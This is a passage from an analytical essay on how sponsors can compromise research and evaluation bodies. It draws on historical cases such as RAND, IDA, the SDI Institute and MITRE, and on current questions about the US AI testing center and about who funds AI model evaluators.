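Mai Elliott, who had worked on the interviews in Saigon, told the story in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010), a history that RAND itself published. Several colleagues at RAND objected that Gouré was choosing interview passages that supported the case for air power. Powerful people wanted his message and kept asking for more briefings, so the bias the book describes did not depend on an order to favor bombing.

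RAND's relations with the Air Force had suffered when it failed to support the B-70 bomber, and a study that found bombing effective could help repair them. But the Pentagon's civilian side, not the Air Force, was paying for the interviews, so the funding did not come from the service that stood to gain most from such a finding.

Gouré may simply have been reporting what the interviews contained. In 1965 the United States greatly increased its bombing and sent large numbers of troops, so fighters captured that year could well have been more discouraged than those captured the year before. Defectors are also more likely than other fighters to have lost heart, so an analyst who relied on them would hear a lot about low morale.

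The best evidence against this explanation comes from inside RAND, where Konrad Kellen studied interviews from 1966 and 1967 and found an enemy that was cohesive and unlikely to break. The Viet Cong's part in the Tet offensive of early 1968 also makes it hard to believe that they were close to collapse. So Gouré erred in the direction officials hoped for, and Kellen avoided that error with similar material.

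Even so, capture is hard to separate from conviction here. Gouré seems to have believed the reports, and may have believed much the same thing before reading the interviews. RAND could drift toward its sponsor's views without anyone changing his mind, as long as officials listened to him more than to Zasloff, Donnell or Kellen and RAND left a popular briefer in charge. An organization can drift this way even if everyone in it is sincere.

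RAND did at least make it possible to correct the mistake. Kellen was free to disagree in writing, and RAND preserved the interviews and later released them, so outsiders could read what the prisoners had said. But the correction came after the optimistic version had reached decision-makers.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative Institute

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was the Reagan administration's research program on defenses against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon office that managed it, SDIO, did no research itself and needed technical help to oversee its contractors. In November 1985 a working group began looking for a way to provide that help. It compared eight options, including hiring more government staff, paying a company or a university, and using an existing research center. The group recommended a new FFRDC called the SDI Institute, which would open with about 50 professionals,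 grow to perhaps 200, and cost less than 1 percent of SDIO's budget.

In *Statement on the Strategic Defense Initiative Institute*, O'Neil (1987), a brigadier general and a deputy at SDIO, made the case for the institute to a Senate subcommittee. O'Neil gave the usual reasons for not relying on companies or government staff. O'Neil also argued that the existing centers were unsuitable because they had other work and each knew some technologies better than others. SDIO wanted advisers who would work only on missile defense.

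O'Neil treated that exclusive focus as an advantage, and for some purposes it was. A dedicated staff would have learned the program thoroughly and would not have had to set it aside for other customers. But the institute would have had no other reason to exist, so engineers who concluded that missile defense could not work would have been arguing for closing their own employer.

O'Neil's partial answer was that the institute would not perform oversight or make policy, which were jobs for others, including Congress. That would be enough if the engineers were only going to help SDIO choose between two sensors. But SDIO's stated mission was to give the President and Congress the information they needed to decide about strategic defense, and the institute would have been evaluating the research behind that information.

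The details of the plan further weakened the institute's independence. The Pentagon invited one group to submit a proposal to run the institute, although others could submit proposals too, and SDIO alone would judge them. SDIO would also review the institute's work plan every six months, and SDIO's director could veto the choice of the institute's president and the heads of its technical departments. Up to half of the trustees could also sit on SDIO's advisory committee, as long as they stayed out of any advice it gave about the institute.

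Eight of the nine existing defense centers that GAO looked at had also received their original contracts without competition. But missile defense was more controversial than most military research, and members of Congress were already arguing about whether it could work. According to Reichhardt's *Pentagon Revives Plans To Create SDI Institute*, they questioned the need for the institute, its staffing and its independence.

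In August 1986 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO whether the plan provided for an independent center. GAO found that the federal rules were too broad to judge the plan by, so it questioned the heads of nine defense research centers and 11 consultants with experience in government, the military, industry and universities.

The consultants agreed that SDIO needed help. They ranked a new center and a new division inside an existing center equal first for overall effectiveness. They ranked the two options that relied on government staff last, mainly because of low salaries and civil service rules. Nine of the 11 wanted some kind of peer review of the proposals, and the other two thought SDIO could judge them on its own.

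Of the 11 people GAO asked about the veto, six thought it would or probably would compromise the institute's independence, and five thought it probably would not. GAO also asked how much of a veto they could accept. Three would allow one over the director only, two would extend it to the technical directors, and one favored a veto without specifying how far down it should go. Three would not accept any veto, and two had no strong view. Six people expected harm and six would accept some form of veto, so at least one of the 11 must have held both opinions.

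That combination is sensible enough. A sponsor has to work closely with a center's president, and it may be worth giving up a little independence to avoid years of hostility. Technical directors, however, supervise the people who write the findings. If the sponsor can block their appointments, engineers who hope for promotion have a reason to avoid writing anything the sponsor would dislike.

The nine heads of existing centers all said a sponsor's veto over staff would compromise independence. Two could accept a veto over the director, but none supported one over the technical directors. The heads were not neutral, since any rule GAO endorsed might later apply to them, but they knew more than the consultants about working with a sponsor. After GAO finished its interviews, the Pentagon said the veto would cover only the president. It did not change its position on peer review, but GAO thought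 the consultants' point on that issue was a good one and told the Pentagon to consider it.

Congress had already stopped the project. The defense authorization act for fiscal 1987 barred the Secretary of Defense from spending money on the institute until Congress specifically authorized it, and an ordinary appropriation would not count as authorization. The administration tried again in 1987. O'Neil told the senators that GAO's findings were "entirely supportive" of a new center, and acknowledged in parentheses that another option had tied with it. His prepared statement did not mention the split over the veto or the advice on peer review. Reichhardt found that nobody in Congress or the administration considered the institute an immediate priority, and it never opened.

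We can't know whether the institute would have been captured. A strong president with a few respected engineers might have told SDIO things it did not want to hear, and Congress might have learned more about missile defense with the institute than without it. But the objection to the design held even without a prediction of bad behavior, because SDIO would have chosen the operator, approved the president, reviewed the work and received the results, and its own future depended on those results.

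The option that tied for first, a division of an existing center, would have removed part of the problem, because the division could have opposed missile defense without putting its parent out of business. Several consultants thought the existing sponsors would refuse to share their centers, or that SDI would disrupt the work already under way. These were real drawbacks, and the Pentagon did not want to accept them.

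### The White House and CAISSI

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it has never had an outside operator like Johns Hopkins to protect its director. The administration employs its staff and is one of the main users of its work.

In April 2026, when the center was still called CAISI, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead it. Burns had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic. According to Duncan of the Washington Post, the White House pushed Burns out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, says the White House did so when it realized he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War had declared it a supply chain risk.

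The Commerce Department described a more ordinary change of plan. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

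If the Post's account is right, the decision not to hire Burns looks more like a reaction to the dispute than a precaution against bias. There is a respectable argument for such a precaution, since someone who has just left a developer may find it hard to judge that developer's models or its competitors'. But if this was the concern, the department could have said so, and a consistent rule would have raised questions about OpenAI as well. The Post's account mentions only Anthropic, though Anthropic was also Burns's more recent employer.

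Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. The departure should not count as evidence of pressure. Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency.

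CAISSI's reporting lines changed too. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed an October report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cited two unnamed former officials who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

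The administration had a practical reason for the move. A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The center plays a part in the administration's plan for testing frontier models before release, and a tester who finds something alarming a week before a launch benefits from knowing whom to call. Some people also thought the move could bring the center more prominence and money. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

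Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. None of them pointed to an altered finding, but outsiders would have trouble detecting one now because the center has stopped publishing its evaluations.

In the late 1950s, the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group was supposed to judge the armed services' competing claims about their weapons, and the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses supplied a division of experts to help. The same person directed that division and served as the government group's director of research. People became unsure whether the nonprofit or the government was responsible for the finished studies, and a congressman investigated.

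In late 1962 the Pentagon ended the double appointments and removed the group's review board from the experts' daily work. Many officers protested that they were losing control of the studies and that the work would become less responsive to real needs. The Pentagon gave them back some control, but it also moved the experts out of the building.

CAISSI's staff may now face the same confusion. An engineer who formally reports to the Commerce Department might get a call from the White House about a draft, and if the draft then changed, it would be hard to tell who was responsible. A formal transfer would at least make that clear. Informal arrangements also depend heavily on particular people. *Stephen Miller’s Role in Official’s Sudden WH Exit Exposed* (Porter, 2026) reports that the White House pushed Cairncross out in November after a series of technology outages, weeks after the report about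 the move.

### Advisers that officials trust

People who favor close ties can reply that an adviser has no effect if nobody in power trusts it. An independent CAISSI that the White House ignored would be of little use in an emergency. The Army's experience with the Operations Research Office partly supports this argument. The office had years of experience and access to the Army's own problems, yet the background studies behind the Army's Hawk air defense missile came from RAND, which had done them for the Air Force.

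I think this objection is right about the need for trust, but it conflates two reasons for trusting advisers. Officials may trust them because they are competent, discreet and quick, or because they can be relied on to agree. Johnson's analysts earned some of the first kind of trust in Korea by going to the front, and the Navy tried to build it by assigning officers to its center for three years at a time. The second kind is more comfortable, but officials learn very little from advisers they trust for that reason. Officials trusted Gouré too much when he told them that bombing was working.

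The Hawk studies also complicate the objection. RAND's analysis reached the Army through a different sponsor, so a study can matter even if it needs a reader other than its original sponsor. Congress, foreign governments and the public might also read CAISSI's work. They may trust it less as the White House trusts it more, particularly if they suspect that White House staff removed the bad news. That loss of trust matters a great deal if others are supposed to rely on the center's tests to decide whether a model is safe, and less if its only job is to advise the President privately.

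A sponsor can get most of what it legitimately needs without controlling the conclusions. It can help choose the questions, set deadlines and complain about late or careless work. It can even have a say in appointing the director, which two of the nine center heads in 1986 were willing to accept. The power to dismiss a director is more dangerous because the sponsor can use it after seeing the findings. Requiring a stated reason and the agreement of an independent board would make it harder to dismiss a director over those findings. The Army could still have ended the Johns Hopkins contract under such a rule, but it would have had to explain what Johnson had done wrong.

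## Dependence on the funder's money

A sponsor with no say over a center's staff or findings can still decide how much money the center gets. Funding dependence means that a center couldn't survive losing one funder. It doesn't prove capture, since a center with a single customer may still tell that customer the truth.

People usually measure dependence by the share of income that comes from the largest funder. That share shows how far the center would shrink if the funder left, but not how likely the funder is to leave or how much time the center would have to adjust. Those depend on who inside the funding organization controls the money, how much warning they have to give and how much the center has saved. Who owns the buildings and savings if the center closes also matters, because a sponsor that would get them back has less to lose by closing it.

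### The B-70 bomber and RAND's budget

In 1961, the Air Force tried to halve RAND's budget after RAND failed to support the service's position on a new supersonic bomber, the B-70. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, that failure particularly annoyed some people in the Air Force. The cut would have left RAND with $7 million, but the money was restored in the Defense Department's budget before it went to Congress.

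By then RAND had a second patron, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian leadership above the armed services. RAND had worked directly for the Office since the late 1950s. The civilians had their own uses for RAND and no attachment to the bomber. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara (1962) said in an off-the-record briefing in March 1962 that only the Air Force had consistently supported the B-70. McNamara was disputing the program with Congress and had reason to make the Air Force look isolated, but his office clearly did not share the Air Force's grievance against RAND.

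The Office of Technology Assessment doesn't say who restored RAND's money or why, so we can't conclude that the second patron saved RAND. Air Force leaders may have relented after making their point. The date is also ambiguous. If "1961" means the fiscal year, the budget went to Congress in early 1960, a year before McNamara took office, and any civilian who restored the money would have belonged to the Eisenhower administration.

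If the Secretary's office did step in, it could do so because it outranked the Air Force. NASA, also a RAND client by then, could have bought more studies but could not have reversed an Air Force budget decision. So the case is weak evidence that having many clients protects a center, and somewhat better evidence that it helps to have one client who can overrule another and has different interests.

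The Air Force saw its relationship with RAND as that of client and lawyer, and it complained that RAND's extensive work for the Secretary's office and others had compromised that relationship. The complaint had some substance, because RAND had developed the budgeting system that McNamara made all the services use, which helped him control the Air Force. A general who told a RAND analyst about a weakness in a missile program could also reasonably wonder whether the Secretary's staff would hear about it. Ten years earlier, an internal Air Force study had objected to RAND representing more than one of the services, because they compete with each other for budgets and responsibilities.

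RAND took on other clients anyway, and the share of its budget that came from its main Air Force contract fell from 95 percent to 68 percent. In 1963 it had 1,100 employees, of whom perhaps 900 did some Air Force work. By 1973 only about 400 did, but RAND still employed about 1,000 people.

But diversification also added administrative work. Researchers made up 51 percent of RAND's staff in 1951, when it had two clients, and 40 percent by 1963. Some of the growth in other staff would have come with size alone, but a dozen clients also meant more contracts to negotiate and more accounts to keep.

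### Line items and project money

Most centers collect their money project by project from the offices whose programs they work on. An engineer's salary may therefore come from the budget of the radar program they are reviewing, and the program's manager can respond to an unwelcome review by ordering less work the next year. A separate line item for the center in the budget takes that decision away from the manager.

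In 1995, line items made up less than a tenth of the Defense Department's spending at its centers. Project Air Force, RAND's center for the Air Force, got most of its money from line items, and RAND's center for the Army got some. Both centers were small, and Project Air Force's allocation for fiscal 1995 was $24 million.

*Federal Contract Research Center Utilization* (1976), a Defense Science Board report, concluded that the study centers most needed line items, but that the commanders in charge of space and electronics programs should keep setting priorities for Aerospace and MITRE. The panel of Pentagon advisers behind the report held hearings with all nine defense centers of the time and their sponsors. The panel was friendly to the centers, and its chairman ran a nonprofit laboratory.

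This distinction makes sense because a program office that is building a satellite needs to be able to tell its engineers what to work on next, while a study center may have to tell the Secretary that the satellite is a mistake. The panel asked how anyone could settle a question objectively across several commands if one of them "controls the purse strings." It also asked, "Who needs too much criticism from paid critics?" to explain why it doubted that the study centers would grow much.

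A line item protects a center from the program manager but not from the service as a whole. The Air Force still proposed how much Project Air Force should get, through a panel that in 1993 consisted of 11 generals and two senior civilians. A line item would not have helped RAND much in the B-70 dispute, because the Air Force wanted the bomber.

Separate funding also gives a hostile committee an easy target. In 1961 the House Appropriations Committee decided that Aerospace paid too much, had excessive overhead and planned to hire too many people. It cut the company's funding and capped its budget item at a level that nobody could raise without the committee's consent. That would have been harder if the money had been spread across dozens of missile and satellite programs. MIT, however, liked having a line item for Lincoln Laboratory because the services and Congress could see it. This visibility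 benefits a center with strong supporters in Congress but may hurt an unpopular one.

### Spending ceilings

Congress was worried about the centers' growth, so in 1964 it extended the idea of a ceiling to the whole group, and in 1967 it began enforcing it. Unlike a budget cut, a ceiling stops the Defense Department from buying more work from the centers even when its offices have the money and want the work done.

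The ceiling made centers less dependent on any single program office. The Defense Science Board found that every center had more requests than it could accept, so if one office withdrew a task in anger, the center could give the staff time to the next office waiting. But the ceiling also gave Congress more power over the centers, because it could limit all of them at once. In 1976 three of the four committees that oversaw the centers' money took action against them, although the defense budget was rising and the Pentagon had promised a new management plan by the end of the session.

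The ceilings also did not keep up with inflation, so the centers had to cut staff or find work elsewhere. In 1968 Congress put a ceiling on all of MITRE's defense work, and that year MITRE's board changed the company's charter to allow work outside the federal government. By 1975, 37 percent of MITRE's professional labor and 46 percent of RAND's went to nondefense projects. The centers that diversified did better financially, but critics accused them of poaching.

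The Defense Science Board thought the Defense Department gained on balance when its research centers also worked for other clients. Those clients shared the overhead costs and kept the staff's skills sharp, though they also took up managers' attention. The board thought each sponsor should check every year that the department was still gaining. In the reorganization that followed, the department nevertheless asked Aerospace to give up its nondefense work and put similar limits on MITRE's main office. By the mid-1990s, nondefense work was less than 5 percent of what Aerospace did. Much of Aerospace's dependence on the department therefore resulted from the department's own decision.

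The timing of budget cuts mattered as well as their size. According to a 1976 Pentagon report, abrupt cuts late in the fiscal year had led to layoffs, damaged morale, and made it harder to keep good people. If a center spends evenly through the year and loses 10 percent of its annual budget with three months left, it must cut spending for those months by 40 percent.

### Reserves and closing rules

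Savings give a center time to recover from such a cut. In an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), Frank Stanton, who chaired RAND's board in the 1960s, recalled pleading with the Pentagon for a little extra money on each job. He wanted enough in the bank to run RAND for "a solid year" without government funding. He thought a group of very bright people would inevitably offend some part of the government. He expected the government to restore the money eventually, and the savings would cover the gap.

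The Air Force had to supply most of the money that would protect RAND from the Air Force. A contract that pays only for costs leaves a center nothing to save, so the center also needs a fee. The Defense Science Board found that the centers' fees were about half of what companies received, and that there was no practicable substitute for them. Fees of that size could pay for equipment and cover late payments, but a center would need many years to save a year's budget from them.

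Centers also could not always spend their savings as they liked. After a House subcommittee investigated Aerospace in 1964 and 1965, Congress required the company to get authorization before buying any building or land, even with its own fee income. One approval in the 1970s took two years.

The source of a center's founding money helps explain who would get its assets if it dissolved. RAND began with help from the Ford Foundation, and its charter gives its assets to scientific, educational and charitable purposes at the foundation's direction. If the foundation no longer exists, a California court will decide. Aerospace got a $5 million advance from the Air Force a week after it was founded, so it did not have to ask a foundation for capital. The Air Force insisted that any assets left after Aerospace's debts were paid go to the government, for the Air Force to dispose of. MITRE's original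 charter left the decision to the President.

The government later made Aerospace's arrangement the general rule. Under the 1984 policy letter, a new center's assets, including its cash reserves and intellectual property, go back to the government if it dissolves. The letter did not settle the matter for RAND, MITRE or the Center for Naval Analyses, which already existed. The rule is fair to taxpayers, who paid for most of the property. But it also means that if a center dissolves, the sponsor may get the money that the trustees saved for a dispute with it.

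These rules apply only when a corporation dissolves. A center that loses its sponsor but finds other customers can keep its buildings, unless the government owns them. RAND's other clients have therefore probably protected it more than its dissolution rule has.

### Short notice in 2025

The Defense Science Board thought replacing the centers would take three to five years of preparation. In 2025 the government gave two nonprofits much less time.

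The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs a research center for the Defense Department, supplies much of its analysis. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The memo reduced the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ordered an end to contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

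Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 people before the order. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that the order also removed most of the office's 100 to 200 contract staff, and that much of the office's money had gone to contracts with the institute. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Office of Senator Warren's *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE* (2026) cites a news report that put the budget cut at 80 percent.

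Hegseth said the order was meant to remove redundant work that the law did not require. The memo contained no criticism of the institute's findings, and the order would have affected its analysts whether their assessments of weapons were favorable or not. The analysts depended on an office that itself depended on the Secretary, so good relations with that office could not protect them.

The break does not seem to have been permanent. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review requested by Senate committee members, describes the institute's center as providing contracted analysis to the office. It also found that the office was relying on the institute's own repository of test data, and asked whether the Defense Department should build one itself. That reliance gives the institute some protection, since a sponsor that dismisses it may lose easy access to years of test results. But this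 kind of protection is bad for the government, and GAO was right to question the reliance.

MITRE had an even narrower escape that April. It runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, a public catalog of known software flaws used by security teams worldwide. On April 15, MITRE confirmed that federal funding for the program would run out the next day. Companies reacted with alarm, and late that night the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the contract, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

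The agency's existing agreement, worth $57.8 million, included an unused option to continue until March 16, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. The agency therefore did not need a new agreement. MITRE thanked the program's users and the government for their support in a statement quoted in Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

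The public outcry may have saved the program, or the agency may have planned to extend the contract all along and been slow with the paperwork. Either way, MITRE's users could complain on the same day because they knew and relied on the catalog. Few outsiders would notice if analysts who write restricted reports for one Pentagon office disappeared.

### An invented example

Two hypothetical evaluators each spend $12 million a year, or $1 million a month. Evaluator A gets 70 percent of its income from one foundation, which has promised a year's notice before it stops paying, and A has saved $6 million. Evaluator B gets 35 percent from its largest donor, but that donor can stop paying with a month's notice, and B has saved $700,000.

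If neither evaluator cuts its spending or finds new money, the time it has after the funder announces its departure is

*T* = *N* + *R* / (*s* × *M*)

where *N* is the notice in months, *R* is the reserve, *s* is the funder's share of income and *M* is the monthly budget.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly shortfall once the funder stops paying | $700,000 | $350,000 |
| Notice | 12 months | 1 month |
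| Months the reserve lasts after that | 8.6 | 2 |
| Total time to respond | 20.6 months | 3 months |
| Yearly budget afterward, with no new funder | $3.6 million | $7.8 million |

By the usual measure A is twice as dependent as B, but it has almost seven times as long to respond to a cut. A could finish a difficult investigation, publish it and still have more than a year to look for another funder, while B might have to start layoffs before its report was ready. A's director therefore has less reason than B's to fear a sudden cut. A lasting cut would be worse for A, which would lose more than two-thirds of its budget if neither center could replace the money, while B would lose about a third.

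B's position is worse if its donors are likely to stop giving at the same time. Suppose a second donor provides another 25 percent and made a fortune at the same company as the first. If the company's shares collapse and both donors stop giving, B would have a little over two months, and could afford only $4.8 million a year afterward.

### Who pays the AI evaluators

The nonprofit Transluce discloses each year how much of its revenue comes from AI developers and their employees, under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In 2025, 6 percent came from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and it holds no equity in developers.

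These shares are low compared with Aerospace, which got nearly all its money from the Defense Department. But the department was buying the rockets, so it generally wanted Aerospace to be hard on the companies that built them. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, have a personal interest in how well Anthropic does. Some of them may give to Transluce because they want tougher scrutiny of their employer, and a gift with no conditions is a reasonable way to support that. The gifts are still a risk, because donors who dislike a report can stop giving.

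The risk depends partly on how the donations are divided among Anthropic employees, which the policy doesn't include. Transluce could easily survive losing one of 40 donors who gave similar amounts, but if one person gave nearly all of this money, a single decision could remove almost a third of its revenue. Even 40 donors might stop together if their wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares, as in the example of Evaluator B. The policy also doesn't include the size of Transluce's reserves or how far ahead its donors have committed to give.

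The 38 percent is a minimum in one respect, because the policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. A founder who left a month earlier and kept all their shares would not count, and neither would an outside investor.

METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier labs (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Transluce also took nothing from developers in 2025. Taking no money from developers removes the most direct form of pressure, the threat to withdraw it. But it doesn't by itself exclude money from the companies' employees and investors, or from charities that those people fund.

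Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, made a broader criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum, arguing that many of its twelve members belong to one network that has grown on money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if a charity with ties to BP and Shell paid for environmental inspections of the two companies.

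Bak-Coleman expected defenders to answer that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold theirs. Those answers deserve more weight than Bak-Coleman's post gives them, because a donor who can no longer profit from a company has less reason to want a favorable report about it. Bak-Coleman replied that the structure still affects whether the public will trust the evaluators, whatever the individuals intend. METR's own conflict-of-interest test partly supports this reply, since the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less.

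The oil comparison is imperfect. An oil company's charity would presumably want lenient inspectors, but many effective altruist donors fund evaluators because they think AI may be extremely dangerous. Their money could push evaluators toward overstating the danger. Curi reported in September that critics were attacking some evaluators for their closeness to both the movement and the companies. These ties could bias a report in opposite directions, but they would not necessarily cancel out.

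AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. This is a fair explanation for shared staff, because few people outside the labs had the necessary skills. It explains shared donors less well, because evaluating frontier models doesn't require money from people who got rich from them.

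Judging an evaluator's dependence on a donor also requires knowing what share of its income the donor provides. A foundation that provides 2 percent of an evaluator's income has little influence over it, but one that provides 60 percent of the income of several evaluators could weaken all of them with one decision. If a government hired two of those evaluators to check each other, both would have reason to worry about the same donor. Outsiders could check for this if evaluators published the names of their largest donors, including those who have never worked for a developer, and the share of income each provides.

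## Control over questions and publication

An evaluator with honest staff and secure funding can still mislead people if someone else picks its questions or withholds its reports. In the late 1940s, the Pentagon wanted to know what an atomic bombing campaign would do to the Soviet Union. One study, the Harmon Report, assumed for the sake of analysis that the Air Force would deliver every bomb. A later study examined how likely that was and cast doubt on whether the attack could be carried out on the planned scale. Someone who saw only the Harmon Report could have accepted everything in it and still overestimated what the bombers could do.

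The choice of questions is the power to decide what an evaluator studies, including what it assumes and leaves out. A developer with this power might ask an evaluator to test whether a model helps people make chemical weapons but not whether it helps them break into computers. Editorial control, in the narrow sense, is the power to decide what the report says. A developer might use it to get "the model complied" changed to "the model sometimes complied." Release authority is the power to decide who may read the report and when. A developer might use it to keep anyone else from ever seeing the report, even if the text is unchanged.

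### The bombing study of 1950

The later study came from the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which the Secretary of Defense set up in December 1948 to give impartial advice to his office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. *Analytical Support for the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), tells the group's history. IDA later supplied the group's civilian experts. The author worked at IDA and acknowledged a possible bias, so he relied mostly on government files when covering IDA's disputes with the group.

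In October 1949 the Air Force and Navy were fighting in Congress over the B-36 bomber. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson told the House Armed Services Committee that the new group would move such questions "into the area of fact." The committee concluded that, except in emergencies, the services should not buy new weapons in bulk until the Joint Chiefs had the group's recommendations.

The group's first report, in ten volumes, found serious weaknesses in aerial refueling, heavy dependence on overseas bases, and poor intelligence about Soviet defenses. The group's director briefed President Truman in January 1950. The research director, the physicist Philip Morse, later recalled that Johnson told Truman the study had found the B-36 a good plane, and that Truman replied, "No, dammit, they said just the opposite." Truman agreed with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that the results should stay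 secret.

Publishing the report would have shown Soviet planners where American bombers were weak, which was a good reason for secrecy. It would also have embarrassed the Air Force, and the public could not tell how much each reason mattered. Morse published the story 27 years later and may have embellished it. If it is roughly right, a President who relied on Johnson's summary would have learned the opposite of what the study found.

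Vannevar Bush had worried about this a few months earlier, when the Pentagon was planning to put the group under the Joint Chiefs alone. In a letter opposing the move, he accepted that the Chiefs might have other reasons to reject a scientific conclusion, but wrote that they should never suppress or distort it and that the record should show when they had overruled it. The group kept two sponsors, the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon's research office.

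### Who shaped the group's reports

Rules issued in 1954 let the group start its own studies, but assignments from its sponsors took precedence. The sponsor that requested a secret report decided who received it, and the sponsors still decided when the group had started the study itself.

The group had the right to choose its own questions but no time to use it. In February 1956, two large assignments occupied nearly all the available staff, and seven other assignments had been waiting since 1954.

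IDA took over the civilian side later that year. A civilian project leader wrote each draft, and a team of civilians and officers criticized it. The draft then went to a review board that included three IDA civilians and three officers. The board's chairman, who worked for IDA and was also the government group's director of research, ruled on whether the report was technically sound. The group's director, a three-star officer, decided whether it answered the assignment before sending it to the sponsor. The finished report named no authors and did not separate IDA's contribution from the officers'.

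Critics complained that the reports were "watered down." The procedure did not require everyone to agree, but each service had a senior representative on the board, and a finding that favored a Navy missile would have to get past the Army and Air Force. This arrangement helped the group catch bias, but a board that stops the Air Force from slanting a report may also keep the report from reaching a clear conclusion. IDA gives no example of a finding that the board weakened, and did not try to judge the quality of the studies in its history.

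In April 1962, a White House review of government contracting concluded that the main advantage of organizations like RAND was their detachment and objectivity. In July, Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research chief, told the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) to send its reports directly to the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense's office. Officers could add a critique, but the review board would only advise. Brown also ended the research director's double appointment.

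The group's director, General William Ennis, replied that the change would leave him so little to do that the Pentagon should abolish his job. The Joint Chiefs wanted Brown to withdraw the order, and said they knew of no case in which military pressure had made a study less objective. The *New York Times* reported the dispute on July 28. Three days later, a House subcommittee under Porter Hardy met with Brown and Ennis to review it. (The Office of Technology Assessment credits the investigation to another congressman, Chester Holifield. IDA's president also testified at separate House hearings on contracting, which may explain the difference.)

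Brown's final instruction, on August 23, dropped the direct channel. IDA's reports would go to the group's director, who would include them as separate parts of the group's own reports. IDA and the officers kept arguing about who ran the work until both organizations got new heads. A new contract then confirmed that the group's director was responsible for IDA's performance.

| Power | 1956 to mid-1962 | From August 1962 |
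|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | The sponsors, after consulting the group | The sponsors, after consulting the group |
| Editorial control | IDA's research director, after a joint review with officers | IDA for its own report, the officers for their commentary |
| Release authority | The sponsor that asked for the study | The group's director, for distribution outside IDA |

IDA had gained control over what its reports said, but not over which questions it studied or who could read the results. In 1966 the Defense Science Board reviewed a sample of its work for the group and found it "highly competent within the limits of the topics discussed." The reviewers suspected that the assignments had been "unduly constrained," but they inferred this from the reports, so it is not strong evidence. In a survey the same year, IDA's users were unanimously supportive, but they had chosen the questions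 IDA studied, so they were unlikely to notice what was missing.

The best argument for letting sponsors control distribution is that they will otherwise ask fewer sensitive questions. The Joint Chiefs said they could give the group war plans because it strictly controlled who saw them. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, formerly of RAND, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Chiefs became warier of contractors. In the late 1960s the group did nearly three studies for the Chiefs for every one it did for the research office, but by the mid-1970s it did about two for the research office for every one for the Chiefs. IDA attributes the shift partly to the leak and partly to the research office's growing need for weapons tests. Publication rules therefore have to protect some secrets, or sponsors will withhold their hardest problems.

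### Rochester's terms and RAND's libraries

When the University of Rochester took over the Center for Naval Analyses in August 1967, it got the Navy to set aside 23 percent of the center's budget for research the center itself initiated. Another 5 percent went to the university's own research on subjects the Navy might find useful.

This was much stronger than the evaluation group's right to start studies when its sponsors had no more urgent work for it. If the center had 100 analysts with similar costs, about 23 could work on its own questions however many requests the Navy made. If the Navy asked which of two aircraft carrier designs was better, some of those analysts could study whether the Navy needed another carrier.

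The set-aside did not require the Navy to read the results. The center's leaders still had reason to keep the Navy happy, because the Navy could give the contract to someone else, as it did in 1983. The Office of Technology Assessment does not record what the center studied with the money, so we can't tell whether the center produced any unwelcome findings.

The 1967 contract promised wider distribution of studies, but this could have meant only distribution to more offices inside the Navy. RAND did more to reach the public by placing its unclassified reports in deposit libraries, where people could read them without asking the Air Force. A sponsor that regretted a report would have had trouble recalling it from those libraries. However, a sponsor could still keep a report out of them by classifying it.

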